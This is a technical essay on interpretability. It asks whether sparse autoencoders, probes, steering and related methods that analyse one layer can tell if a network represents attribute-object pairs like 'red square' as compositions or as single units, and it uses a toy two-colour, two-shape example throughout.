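# Compositional structure in activation space: when analysing one layer misreads attribute-object pairs such as "red square"

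## Features, directions and sparse dictionaries

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, and passes it on. When an image model receives a picture of a red square, a middle layer may produce a vector with a thousand entries, and usually no single entry represents "red" or "square". Interpretability researchers try to break such vectors into parts that a person can name, and to work out what the network does with them. Those who study compositional structure examine how a network links an attribute to the object that has it.

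The smallest useful case has two colours and two shapes, {red, blue} × {square, circle}, giving four possible single-object pictures. Write R, B, S and C for the attribute values and RS, RC, BS and BC for the pairs. A network could represent a red square as the sum of a direction for red and a direction for square. It could give red squares their own direction, with no special relation to the directions for red circles or blue squares. Or it could store red and square separately and add a link between them. The link hardly matters for a single object, but it becomes very important when the picture also contains a blue circle.

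Methods that decompose the activations of one layer can misread attribute-object pairs in two ways. They may report four colour-shape pairs where the later layers use colour and shape separately, or report separate colours and shapes where the later layers use the pair. Both errors cause problems for somebody who wants to remove the influence of red. If the method wrongly reports pairs, they have to find a long list of units that each combine red with something else, and they will probably miss a few. If it wrongly reports separate parts, they get a red direction that the later layers may never use on its own.

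### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents: the colour red, say, or a text's being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three working definitions of the term without becoming attached to any of them, and built their work on a claim about format. Under this claim, the linear representation hypothesis, each feature *i* has a fixed direction **v**ᵢ in the space of activation vectors. The activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value *a*ᵢ that its feature takes on the input at hand:

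**x** = Σ *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ

Only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. The network may use any amount of nonlinear computation to determine from pixels whether something is red.

For a network that adds colour and shape, the formula gives **x**_RS = **v**_R + **v**_S, and likewise for the other three pictures. Swapping the circle for a square then adds the same vector to the activation, whatever the colour: **x**_RS − **x**_RC = **v**_S − **v**_C = **x**_BS − **x**_BC. The classic example is word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If each pair has its own direction, **x**_RS is **v**_RS and no such equation has to hold. Both networks still fit the hypothesis. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, so linearity alone is not enough to determine whether a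 network adds colour and shape or gives each pair its own direction.

Evidence that representations add often leaves open whether an attribute and its object do. In an example from *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), the representation of an elephant plus the representation of a pink ball comes close to the representation of a picture containing both. Whole objects therefore add, at least roughly, but the example doesn't show whether the representation of "pink ball" is itself the sum of representations of "pink" and "ball".

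### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and networks seem to need far more features than that. In superposition, a network represents more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up some of any other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to it.

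Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks do this. They generated artificial inputs with 20 features, each of them zero with some fixed probability, used a linear map to compress the 20 values into 5 numbers, and trained the network to recover the 20. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, at first by placing two features in opposite directions along one line. A version without a ReLU at the output (the function that replaces negative numbers with zero) never stored more than five. Elhage and colleagues knew the true features because they had made them up, but nobody has a list of the true features for a real network, and they wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over.

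The opposite-ends arrangement suits the four pictures well. One number represents colour, with red at +1 and blue at −1, and a second represents shape, with square at +1 and circle at −1, so two dimensions hold four features. A red square is (1, 1), a red circle (1, −1), a blue square (−1, 1) and a blue circle (−1, −1). Applying a ReLU to the colour number gives the value of red, and flipping the number's sign first gives the value of blue.

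In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error this arrangement causes when the two features are independent and each is present with probability *p*. Both are present with probability *p*², in which case they cancel to zero and the decoder wrongly outputs zero for each. The ReLU decoder recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% for *p* = 0.01 but only 57% for *p* = 0.3. The best linear decoder recovers half at every *p*. A single object cannot be both red and blue all over, so the two features never cancel when each picture contains one object. If a picture contains a red object and a blue one, the colour number is zero, exactly as it would be if there were no colour at all.

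*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

Superposition is easy to confuse with polysemanticity, the tendency of many individual neurons to respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of vision-language models, describes a neuron in the 16th layer that responds most to pictures with squares, circles and the colour pink, and hypothesises that sharing neurons in this way makes the model mix up which colour goes with which shape. However, polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition because a rotation alone produces them, as Shi and colleagues show.

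Rotating the two-number code by 45 degrees moves the red square from (1, 1) to (√2, 0), the blue circle to (−√2, 0), and the red circle and the blue square onto the other axis. The first neuron is now positive for red squares, negative for blue circles and zero for the other two. An analyst examining one neuron at a time would report detectors for pairs, even though the rotation preserves all the information and the angles between feature directions.

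### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, the analyst has to search for the directions. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for finding important directions in data, returns at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few. Analysts usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a small network trained separately on activation vectors from one layer of the network under study.

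An activation vector **x** enters the encoder, which holds a weight vector **e**ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ for each of its latents, the elements of its dictionary. There are usually many times more latents than dimensions. The encoder computes

*z*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

so a latent whose weighted sum comes out negative stays at zero, and those above zero count as active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up one direction **d**ᵢ per active latent, scaled by its activation, plus a constant offset **c**:

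**x̂** = **c** + Σ *z*ᵢ**d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all the weights to make two things small at once, the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** (the reconstruction loss) and a penalty on the activity of the latents:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The number λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparse activity. Without some limit on activity, a dictionary this large could reconstruct the vectors in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

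An SAE with four latents reconstructs the red square at (1, 1) without error if its encoder and decoder directions are (1, 0) for red, (−1, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for square and (0, −1) for circle, and all biases are zero. The weighted sums are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the activations after the ReLU are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1).

Sparsity can be measured by L0, the number of active latents, or by L1, the sum of the absolute values of their activations. Both equal 2 for the red square, but if the activations were 1 and 0.01, L0 would still be 2 while L1 would be 1.01. L0 is closer to what people mean by a short explanation, but it changes only in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. The original design therefore penalises L1.

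This substitution also makes the latents' magnitudes too small. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the L1 penalty as a competition in which each latent's magnitude has to be justified by its contribution to the reconstruction, which pushes all magnitudes down. In the example, the loss for each active latent is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is smallest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives red a value of 0.9 when its true value is 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. As Shi and colleagues describe, the TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest weighted sums on each input, while the JumpReLU SAE gives every latent a learned threshold and penalises L0 through an approximate gradient.

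The word "latent" leaves open whether an element of the dictionary matches a feature that the network uses, and it should, as the four pictures show. The dictionary with one latent per attribute value is a product representation. A composed representation instead has one latent per pair, here with directions (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2, (−1, 1)/√2 and (−1, −1)/√2. Both reconstruct all four activation vectors exactly, but the composed representation uses one active latent for each vector and the product representation uses two. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour pairs whatever the later layers do.

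Researchers disagree about how far to trust a trained dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* is hopeful that if networks use superposition, SAEs should recover the underlying features. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, and their reasons seem strong. They cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. They also cite Braun and colleagues, who found that an ordinary SAE used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output and later activations used two. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the output. Reconstruction loss rewards a dictionary for covering whatever varies most in a layer, which may be of little use to the network.

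### Four codes for coloured shapes

Neuroscientists encountered a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1989 Thorpe described four ways a group of neurons might represent coloured shapes, and Olah (2023) used them in *Distributed Representations* to comment on superposition. Each neuron in these codes is either on or off. For each code, it helps to ask what a neuron in the next layer could select linearly, that is, by firing when a weighted sum of the code's neurons exceeds a threshold.

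In the local code, every pair has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues count 16 neurons for four shapes in four colours. The code uses many neurons, but it lets a later neuron select any set of pairs. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once without confusion. However, it can mislead researchers who use linear probes, which are linear classifiers fitted to activations to test whether a property is present. A probe for red would succeed perfectly by adding up the neurons for red squares, red circles and so on, even though the code, as Olah reads it, has no red feature.

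The semi-local code has one neuron per colour and one per shape, eight in all for the same sixteen stimuli. A later neuron can select red, or squares, or red squares (by requiring both neurons to be on). It cannot select red squares and blue circles while leaving out red circles and blue squares. Suppose it could, with weights *w* and threshold *t*. Then *w*_R + *w*_S and *w*_B + *w*_C would both exceed *t*, and *w*_R + *w*_C and *w*_B + *w*_S would both fall short of it. But the two sums above the threshold add up to the same total as the two below it, which is a contradiction. A later neuron can select such a mixed set from a composed representation but not from a product representation, so forming pairs can help a network whose task requires these sets.

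Thorpe's semi-distributed code also keeps colour and shape apart, but spreads each over shared neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Each neuron also helps represent other colours or shapes, so every neuron is polysemantic. The natural units are combinations of neurons, or directions, and Olah reads the code as composable colour and shape features in superposition. A later neuron can detect green by adding A and B and firing only when both are on, as long as no other colour uses both. The code for each colour-shape pair is still a colour part plus a shape part, so the contradiction that rules out mixed sets in the semi-local code applies here too.

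The highly distributed code numbers the sixteen stimuli in binary, using four neurons. A later neuron can select almost nothing from this code linearly. In a two-neuron version for the running example, let 00 stand for red square, 11 for red circle, 01 for blue square and 10 for blue circle. Squares are easy to select because their first digit is 0. Red stimuli are those whose two digits are equal, and no weighted sum with a threshold can test for that. The features have also changed, because a code like this, like the local code, represents whole pairs rather than separate colours and shapes that combine.

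### Composition against superposition

Olah argues that the four codes vary along two separate dimensions, which he calls composition and superposition, rather than on a single scale from least to most distributed. He also argues that these two dimensions compete for the same resource.

A layer of *d* binary neurons has 2^*d* possible states. If *m* features can combine freely, each on or off regardless of the others, the layer has to distinguish 2^*m* combinations, so *m* cannot exceed *d*. If the features never occur together, the layer can hold 2^*d* of them, one per state, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. Four neurons can therefore carry four features that mix in every possible way or sixteen stimuli that never occur together, but not both in full. Olah therefore warns about the term "distributed representation". People credit such representations with both generalising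 to new combinations and storing more features than neurons, but the first benefit comes from composition and the second from superposition, and to some extent a network must give up some of one to get more of the other.

Sparsity reduces the conflict between compositionality and superposition. Red, blue, square and circle could occur in 2⁴ = 16 on-off combinations, but a picture with one object shows only four of them. With four colours and four shapes, it is 16 combinations out of 256. Olah calls the unused combinations holes in the compositional space, and a network can use them to store other features. The semi-distributed code can therefore be both compositional and superposed. Colours exclude one another and can share neurons, as can shapes, but a colour and a shape have to appear together, so they need separate neurons.

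The number of features that can fit depends on what one holds fixed. Olah notes that if at most a fixed number of features are active at a time, the number that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In the toy setting of Elhage and colleagues, each feature is active with a fixed probability, so adding features also means more are active at once, and the number that fit grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Olah calls his note informal and warns that it may contain mistakes, but the counting argument is elementary and agrees with results on sparse signals that mathematicians had already proved.

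### Representing a feature and recovering it

A later layer can use a feature stored along a direction only if it can recover the feature's value. Elhage and colleagues treated storage and recovery as going together, on the grounds that a neuron can select any linearly represented feature in a single step. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a sum of feature values times representation vectors, **x** = Σ *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector **p**ᵢ whose dot product with **x** returns *a*ᵢ to within a small error.

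A feature's representation vector and its probe vector can differ. Suppose red is represented by **v**_R = (1, 0) and square by **v**_S = (0.6, 0.8), so that the two overlap and a red square is their sum, (1.6, 0.8). Reading red along **v**_R gives 1.6, which is too high because square contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, the right value. It works because it is at right angles to **v**_S, which **v**_R need not be. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which a feature's representation and probe vectors are almost at right angles, though this does not happen if all the vectors have length one. In an SAE, the decoder direction corresponds to the representation vector and the encoder weights to the probe vector. Researchers have wondered which of the two is a feature's "true" direction, and on this account the question has no single answer.

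The width a layer needs depends on how its features are recovered. Suppose there are *m* features, at most *k* of which are active on any input. If any recovery method is allowed, a width of order *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. The method behind that result, basis pursuit, searches all feature values that would produce the observed activation vector and picks the set with the smallest L1 norm. A single linear readout cannot run this search. Garg and colleagues prove that it needs a width of at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*), and that order *k*² log *m* is enough. The *k*² factor arises because interference from the active features adds up. If the total error may be at most ε, each of the *k* active features can contribute only about ε/*k*, and reducing the overlaps between random directions by a factor of *k* takes about *k*² times as many dimensions. Doubling the number of active features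 therefore roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit and quadruples the width needed for a linear readout.

Adding a bias and a ReLU after the linear step does not fix the problem, according to the same paper. This is compatible with the example from Shi and colleagues, in which a ReLU raised recovery from half the variance to nearly all of it, because the two papers use different criteria. Shi and colleagues average the error over inputs, so a rare collision adds little to the average, whereas Garg and colleagues require the readout to succeed on every input with up to *k* active features, including inputs with collisions.

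The width may depend steeply on *k*, but it depends only logarithmically on *m*, so the number of features a layer can make linearly accessible still grows exponentially with its width. Garg and colleagues observe that the next layer has only as many linear probes as neurons. A layer can therefore make "red", "square" and "red square" all linearly accessible even if no single later neuron reads any of them.

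## What makes "red square" a feature of the model

If one layer can make "red", "square" and "red square" all linearly accessible, an analyst cannot tell from accessibility alone which of the three the network uses. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which are directions that describe the statistics of a layer's activation vectors, from features of the model, which are directions that the network's later computations use.

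Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and returns their sum, and that *y* happens to equal *x*² throughout its data. Every input then lies on a curve, and so does every activation vector in a layer that copies the two numbers. An analyst studying that layer can describe each vector with one number, its position along the curve, and may well report this position as a feature. However, the network does not use it. Given 3 and 1, a pair that never occurs in the data, the network returns 4, because it adds the two inputs whether or not *y* equals *x*².

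Real data contain a huge number of such regularities, and a network of limited size can learn to use only some of them. The rest still appear in the activations, because activations are transformed inputs. It may therefore be harder to fully describe a layer's activations than to fully describe what the network does with them.

One proposed way to make the distinction precise is to define features of the activations as those that give the shortest description of the activation vectors, in bits, and features of the model as those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible. Every feature is a node in this graph, and an edge means that one feature helps compute another. The best decomposition has the fewest edges and clearly separate modules for separate jobs.

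These definitions can disagree about the four pictures. Suppose the pictures are equally common and a code records separately whether each latent is on or off. A pair latent is on a quarter of the time and takes about 0.81 bits to record, so four take 3.2 bits per picture. An attribute latent is on half the time and takes one bit, so four take 4 bits. The shorter description uses pairs, for reasons close to those that lead sparse dictionaries to learn pairs. Now suppose the next layer has one unit for each colour and one for each shape. Attribute latents need four edges to reach these units, while pair latents need eight, because "red square" must connect to both the red unit and the square unit, so the simpler graph uses attributes. If the next layer has one unit per pair instead, the edge counts swap, even though the analysed layer's activations are the same.

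Nobody can search all the decompositions of a large network for the simplest graph, so researchers test candidate features such as "red square".

### The interaction component

One candidate test concerns geometry: do the activation vectors for the four pictures add up from a colour part and a shape part? Write *i* for the colour and *j* for the shape, and split each pair's vector as follows:

**x**_ij = mean + colour_i + shape_j + **p**_ij

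The mean is the average of all four vectors. The colour part for red is the average of the two red vectors minus the mean, and the other colour and shape parts are calculated the same way. What remains of each vector after subtracting the mean and its colour and shape parts is **p**_ij, the interaction component. Statisticians use the same split in a two-way analysis of variance.

A single contrast isolates the interaction component:

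**x**_RS − **x**_RC − **x**_BS + **x**_BC

The mean, the colour parts and the shape parts cancel, so the contrast is zero for a pure sum. Otherwise it equals 4**p**_RS, because with two colours and two shapes the four interaction components differ only in sign. In the two-number code, where red and square are +1 and blue and circle are −1, the contrast is (1, 1) − (1, −1) − (−1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0).

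If we add a third neuron that outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else, the contrast becomes (0, 0, 1) and the interaction component for a red square is (0, 0, ¼). Only a quarter of the detector's output counts as interaction. The rest is split equally among the mean, the colour part and the shape part, because the detector is also, on average, more active for red things than for blue ones and for squares than for circles. An interaction component is thus evidence that a layer treats pairs specially, but it is not the "red square" direction.

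The local code, with one neuron for each pair, has the contrast (1, −1, −1, 1). Colour, shape and interaction each account for a third of the code's variance, so two thirds of the variance looks additive even though the code consists entirely of pair neurons. With four colours and four shapes, the additive share falls to 40%. The dense two-neuron code (00 for red square, 11 for red circle, 01 for blue square, 10 for blue circle) has the contrast (0, −2) and leads to the opposite error. Although it distinguishes red from blue perfectly, an additive analysis would find no colour in it, because the red vectors and the blue vectors have the same average.

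In a real network, the size and position of the shape also affect the activations, and the contrast will never be exactly zero. An analyst has to average over many pictures and check whether the contrast is large compared with the variation caused by size and position.

Even when a layer's contrast is exactly zero, later layers may still use the pair. For example, a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(colour + shape − 1) from the two-number code outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three combinations, although the layer it takes as input is purely additive. Conversely, a layer may have a large interaction component that no later computation uses.

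Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter definition in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if it does not split into lower-dimensional features that either vary independently or never occur together. Their main examples are circles that represent the days of the week and the months of the year. If the four pictures are equally common, the colour-shape plane is reducible in both ways, because colour and shape vary independently and the four pairs never occur together. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer attributes to pairs. Whether colour and shape vary independently also depends on how often each picture occurs, which is a fact about the data. Engels and colleagues also intervened on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to gather evidence that the models compute with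 the circles.

### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe can succeed, as Olah observed of the local code, by performing an addition that the network itself may never perform.

Codes without pair neurons can have the same problem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough random network. In a simulation, they passed two hidden numbers through a fixed random map and then through a small network. When the network had about 100 neurons, a probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even though the network was untrained.

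They propose a measure called reverse predictivity, which is the share of the variance in the activations that the properties predict, rather than how well the activations predict the properties. The wide untrained networks scored about 0.2. A network of 1,024 neurons trained to report the two numbers scored 0.99 with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 without one, although probes recovered the numbers perfectly in both cases. Their second diagnostic tests whether the leading principal components are linear functions of the properties, and a third tests whether a probe trained under one condition works under another.

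On drawings of four people and two animals, a probe on the pretrained image model DINOv3 explained 88% of the variance in the figures' positions. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy of the model. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained the probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the average correlation between its output and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 (from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained copy). Pretraining gave the model more than random features, but most of its activity does not represent position.

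These diagnostics measure how much of a layer a property occupies, so they still describe only the activations. The local code would pass the reverse test even though it contains only pair neurons, because colour and shape explain two thirds of its variance, the most that any two properties could linearly explain. Kutluozen and colleagues allow for this by treating high scores as necessary but not sufficient. They also warn that variance-based measures underweight features on sparse or low-variance directions, which a network might rely on heavily.

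Probes can also make a model appear to run a whole algorithm. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a transformer learns to return digit *D* of a number *N* in base *B*. The textbook method computes *B*^*D*, divides *N* by it, rounds down, and takes the result modulo *B*. Linear probes recovered each intermediate quantity with an R² of at least 0.94, at layers that roughly matched the order of the steps. But these quantities were already substantially decodable before training, when the network could not have been running the method.

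### XORs that the model has no obvious reason to compute

The exclusive or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one of them holds. The XOR of "red" and "square" is true for red circles and blue squares, and false for red squares and blue circles. The interaction component has the same pattern of signs. If a layer is a pure sum, no linear probe can read the XOR, for the same reason that no neuron could select a mixed set from the semi-local code. A linear probe that reads the XOR is therefore evidence of an interaction component.

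Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, set out to refute Rohin Shah's suggestion that language models often make XORs linearly readable for no obvious reason. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then trained probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. The model has no obvious use for the XOR of speaker and negation, which is true when exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the sentence contains *not*" holds. Yet the probe for this XOR was perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements, as were the probes for every other XOR Marks tried. After Marks centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, no probe could detect negation, but the XOR of negation and speaker was still readable.

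If models represent XORs as strongly as ordinary features, probes should fail when tested on data that differ from their training data. For example, we can add a third number to the two-number code, equal to the product of the first two, and train a probe for red on squares only. The red square is (1, 1, 1) and the blue square is (−1, 1, −1), so the direction that separates them by the widest margin is (1, 0, 1). The red circle (1, −1, −1) and the blue circle (−1, −1, 1) both score 0 along this direction, so the probe cannot tell them apart. If the third number is only half as large, the direction becomes (1, 0, ½). The two circles then score 0.75 and −0.75, and the probe classifies both correctly, though with a smaller margin than for squares.

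Marks's results look more like the weaker version. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but transfer from unnegated to negated statements was less reliable. Negation lined up with the first principal component and speaker with the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards.

Marks doubted that the XORs arise by chance in any large network, because probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights did not support this. Marks favoured the explanation that many useful features each correlate slightly with "Alice and *not*" and that a probe can add up these weak signals, but was not satisfied with it. A reader of the post suggested interference instead, meaning that the model computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present. Any such systematic difference produces a non-zero contrast, even if no later computation depends on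 the XOR. I find it hard to distinguish the two explanations on this evidence.

Another reader only partly reproduced the finding in a different model. Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on the speaker's name and on the sentiment of a product review, but reached at most 75% on their XOR. The reader described these results as preliminary.

A later paper, *Compressed Computation* (2025), helps explain the weaker version. It examines a toy network in which both a feature and its XOR with another feature can be read from the same few classes of neuron. The readout weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for the feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the feature over the XOR, which would explain why probes generalise as well as they do.

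*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) instead studied a task that requires an XOR. Small transformers learned Rule 150, in which each cell's next state is the XOR of its own state and those of its two neighbours. Probes for the XOR were at chance before the second layer and reached 98.4% after it. Zeroing that layer's output completely destroyed performance. Zeroing a whole layer removes much besides the XOR, but because the task requires an XOR, this result is far better evidence that the model uses it than Marks's probes could provide.

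### Steering and ablation

One objection to this distinction is that researchers can already test whether a network uses a feature by changing the network's activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. They can steer the network by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or ablate the feature by removing the activations' component along that direction.

Those who defend the distinction accept that such experiments give some evidence of a causal role. But they reply that nobody knows what the ideal behaviour after an intervention would be, so the experiments can't distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the one the network reads, pushing activations along it has 90% of the effect of pushing them the same distance along the true direction, and pushing slightly further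 hides the difference.

Steering can suggest that a network has a "red square" feature when it actually reads colour and shape separately from the two-number code. Adding (2, 2), which lies along the pair direction (1, 1)/√2, moves the activation from the blue circle at (−1, −1) to the red square at (1, 1). The output then changes to "red" and "square", as it would if the network had a "red square" feature.

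In the local code, the neurons stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, in that order. To steer from blue to red, we add the difference between the average red vector and the average blue vector, which is (½, ½, −½, −½). This changes the blue square from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (½, ½, ½, −½). If the output layer computes "red" by adding the first two neurons and "square" by adding the first and third, it returns 1 for both, as it does for a real red square, whose vector is (1, 0, 0, 0). But a later neuron that fires only when the red-square neuron exceeds 0.8 would respond to the real red square but not to the steered one, and an analyst who checked only the colour and shape outputs would not notice the difference.

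With these pictures, the analyst can do better by replacing the blue square's activation vector with that of an actual red square, which gives the ideal behaviour to compare against. Most latents in a language model have no matched set of inputs like this.

Steering also finds directions that simple decoders miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which are added to a language model's activations to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer, could decode the answer in 61 of 72 task-model combinations. In five others, only a small nonlinear network could decode it. These few cases show that a failed linear readout does not rule out a causal role.

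### Reading by a later component

The remaining criterion is whether a later component reads the direction, which comes closest to the definition of a feature of the model. Suppose a layer has ten neurons that each compute ReLU(*ax* + *b*) with different values of *a* and *b*, and the next layer takes one weighted sum of them to approximate *x*². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters to the network. The outgoing weights specify that direction, but an SAE or a principal component analysis of the ten activations need not identify it.

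The weights are harder to use in a large network. A layer of 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions in superposition, each using ten neurons, so the directions that matter would overlap with many by-products of the computation. An analyst can also use gradients, which measure how much a later quantity changes when the activations change slightly. Gradients therefore provide information about how the network uses the activations, which the activations alone do not.

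The criterion still needs care, because almost any direction has some effect on a later component. If one neuron reads colour along (1, 0) and another reads shape along (0, 1), the pair direction (1, 1)/√2 contributes 0.71 to each. Both neurons therefore respond to "red square", although one responds only to its colour and the other only to its shape. To see this, the analyst has to compare the effects of "red square" with those of "red circle" and "blue square". Using attributions to separate colour from shape is based on the same idea.

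### Atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proposes a criterion that does not depend on later layers. It assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* directions from a dictionary of *M*, each multiplied by a nonnegative value that a suitable method can recover from the vector. Under this criterion, the dictionary's features are atomic if no other efficient dictionary describes the same vectors exactly.

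A rival dictionary counts as efficient if it has the same size and the same maximum number of features per input as the atomic dictionary, if it uses fewer features per input, or if it is smaller and uses less than twice as many per input. The first theorem states that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one, provided that every set of *K* features occurs together in the inputs, at strengths varied enough that the resulting vectors do not all fall into a few smaller subspaces.

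Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk from the window every day. The single word "sidewalktree" would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for the two things. The separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once the situations vary enough.

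Whether the pairs or the separate attributes count as features depends on the range of inputs. Suppose red, blue, square and circle have four independent directions, and each is at full strength whenever it appears. A dictionary of the four pairs then describes each of the four pictures with one feature, and it satisfies the conditions of the theorem with *K* = 1. The pairs are the atoms, even if the next layer reads only colour and shape. Adding more varied inputs, such as pale and vivid squares or red skies with no square in them, favours separate attributes, because the pair directions alone can no longer rebuild every vector.

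According to a second theorem, an SAE whose dictionary is too small to hold every atom should still recover the most common ones if it is trained with the right sparsity. Larger dictionaries should keep these atoms and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on the outputs of two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

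Peng and colleagues also tested whether large SAEs recover broad and narrow features together. A small SAE had a latent for texts beginning with "a". This latent broke up in medium-sized SAEs, where some latents mixed "begins with a" with a narrower feature such as "begins with ab", but it returned in the largest SAE. They call these mixtures molecules. On their account, a "red square" latent could also be a molecule, formed because the dictionary was too small or its sparsity limit too tight. There is some direct evidence for the second cause, because the latent stopped breaking up when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at a time. The evidence for the mixtures is more circular, because they treated the largest SAE's latents as the atoms when breaking down those of the smaller SAEs.

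All these tests compare dictionaries with one another or with labels that people supplied. They are good evidence that some features of the activations are stable, which many researchers had doubted. But the embeddings are the models' final outputs, so no later layers use them, and Peng and colleagues leave the intermediate layers of language models for future work.

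## Why a sparse dictionary learns pairs instead of attributes

An SAE with four latents, trained on the four pictures, will tend to learn the pairs even if every later layer uses colour and shape separately. The composed and product representations both reconstruct the activations exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the composed representation because its L0 is 1 rather than 2.

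An L1 penalty favours pairs too. Suppose the directions for red and square, **v**_R and **v**_S, have length one and are at right angles. By Pythagoras, their sum has length √2. A pair latent whose decoder direction has length one can then reconstruct the red square with an activation of √2 (about 1.41), while separate red and square latents need an activation of 1 each, for a total of 2. (Analysts usually fix the length of the decoder directions because an SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by combining tiny activations with very long directions.) The pair also has the lower penalty when the directions overlap. For example, the sum of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) has length 1.79, which is still below 2. The pair loses its advantage only if the two directions coincide.

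A pair latent also has to stay at zero for the other three pictures. If all four attributes have directions at right angles, the red circle and the blue square each share one direction with the red square, so a plain weighted sum would respond to each of them half as strongly as to the red square. A negative bias removes this response, because ReLU(√2(**v**_R + **v**_S) · **x** − √2) equals √2 for the red square and zero for the other three. An ordinary SAE encoder can therefore detect pairs.

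Weakening the L1 penalty doesn't make the SAE favour attributes. With L1 shrinkage included, the loss per picture is √2λ − λ²/4 with pair latents and 2λ − λ²/2 with attribute latents. These losses are 0.27 and 0.38 at λ = 0.2, and 0.028 and 0.040 at λ = 0.02. Pair latents have the lower loss at every λ that leaves the attribute latents active. A TopK SAE that keeps one latent per picture can reconstruct the pictures only with pair latents. If it keeps two, both dictionaries can reconstruct them, but the pair dictionary needs only one latent per picture, so in a real layer the SAE can use the other for something else.

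An analyst could build the product structure into the dictionary, with one group of latents for colours, another for shapes, and one active latent in each. This requires already knowing that the network reads colour and shape separately, which the analyst can't determine from the activations. A real layer also contains an unknown number of features besides these four.

Two networks can have identical activations at the analysed layer even if later layers use attributes in one network and pairs in the other. An SAE would get the same training data from both, so the dictionary it learns can't reflect this difference and will mismatch at least one of them. The network may use the sparser dictionary, but sparsity is not evidence that it does.

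Defenders of SAEs reply that a dictionary of pairs is still useful. Latents for red squares and red circles show that the layer represents colour and shape, which might not be clear from the raw neurons. This is a fair point if the goal is to list what a layer represents, but it is weaker if the goal is to remove red or to predict what the network does with a combination missing from the dictionary.

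### When attributes are the sparser choice

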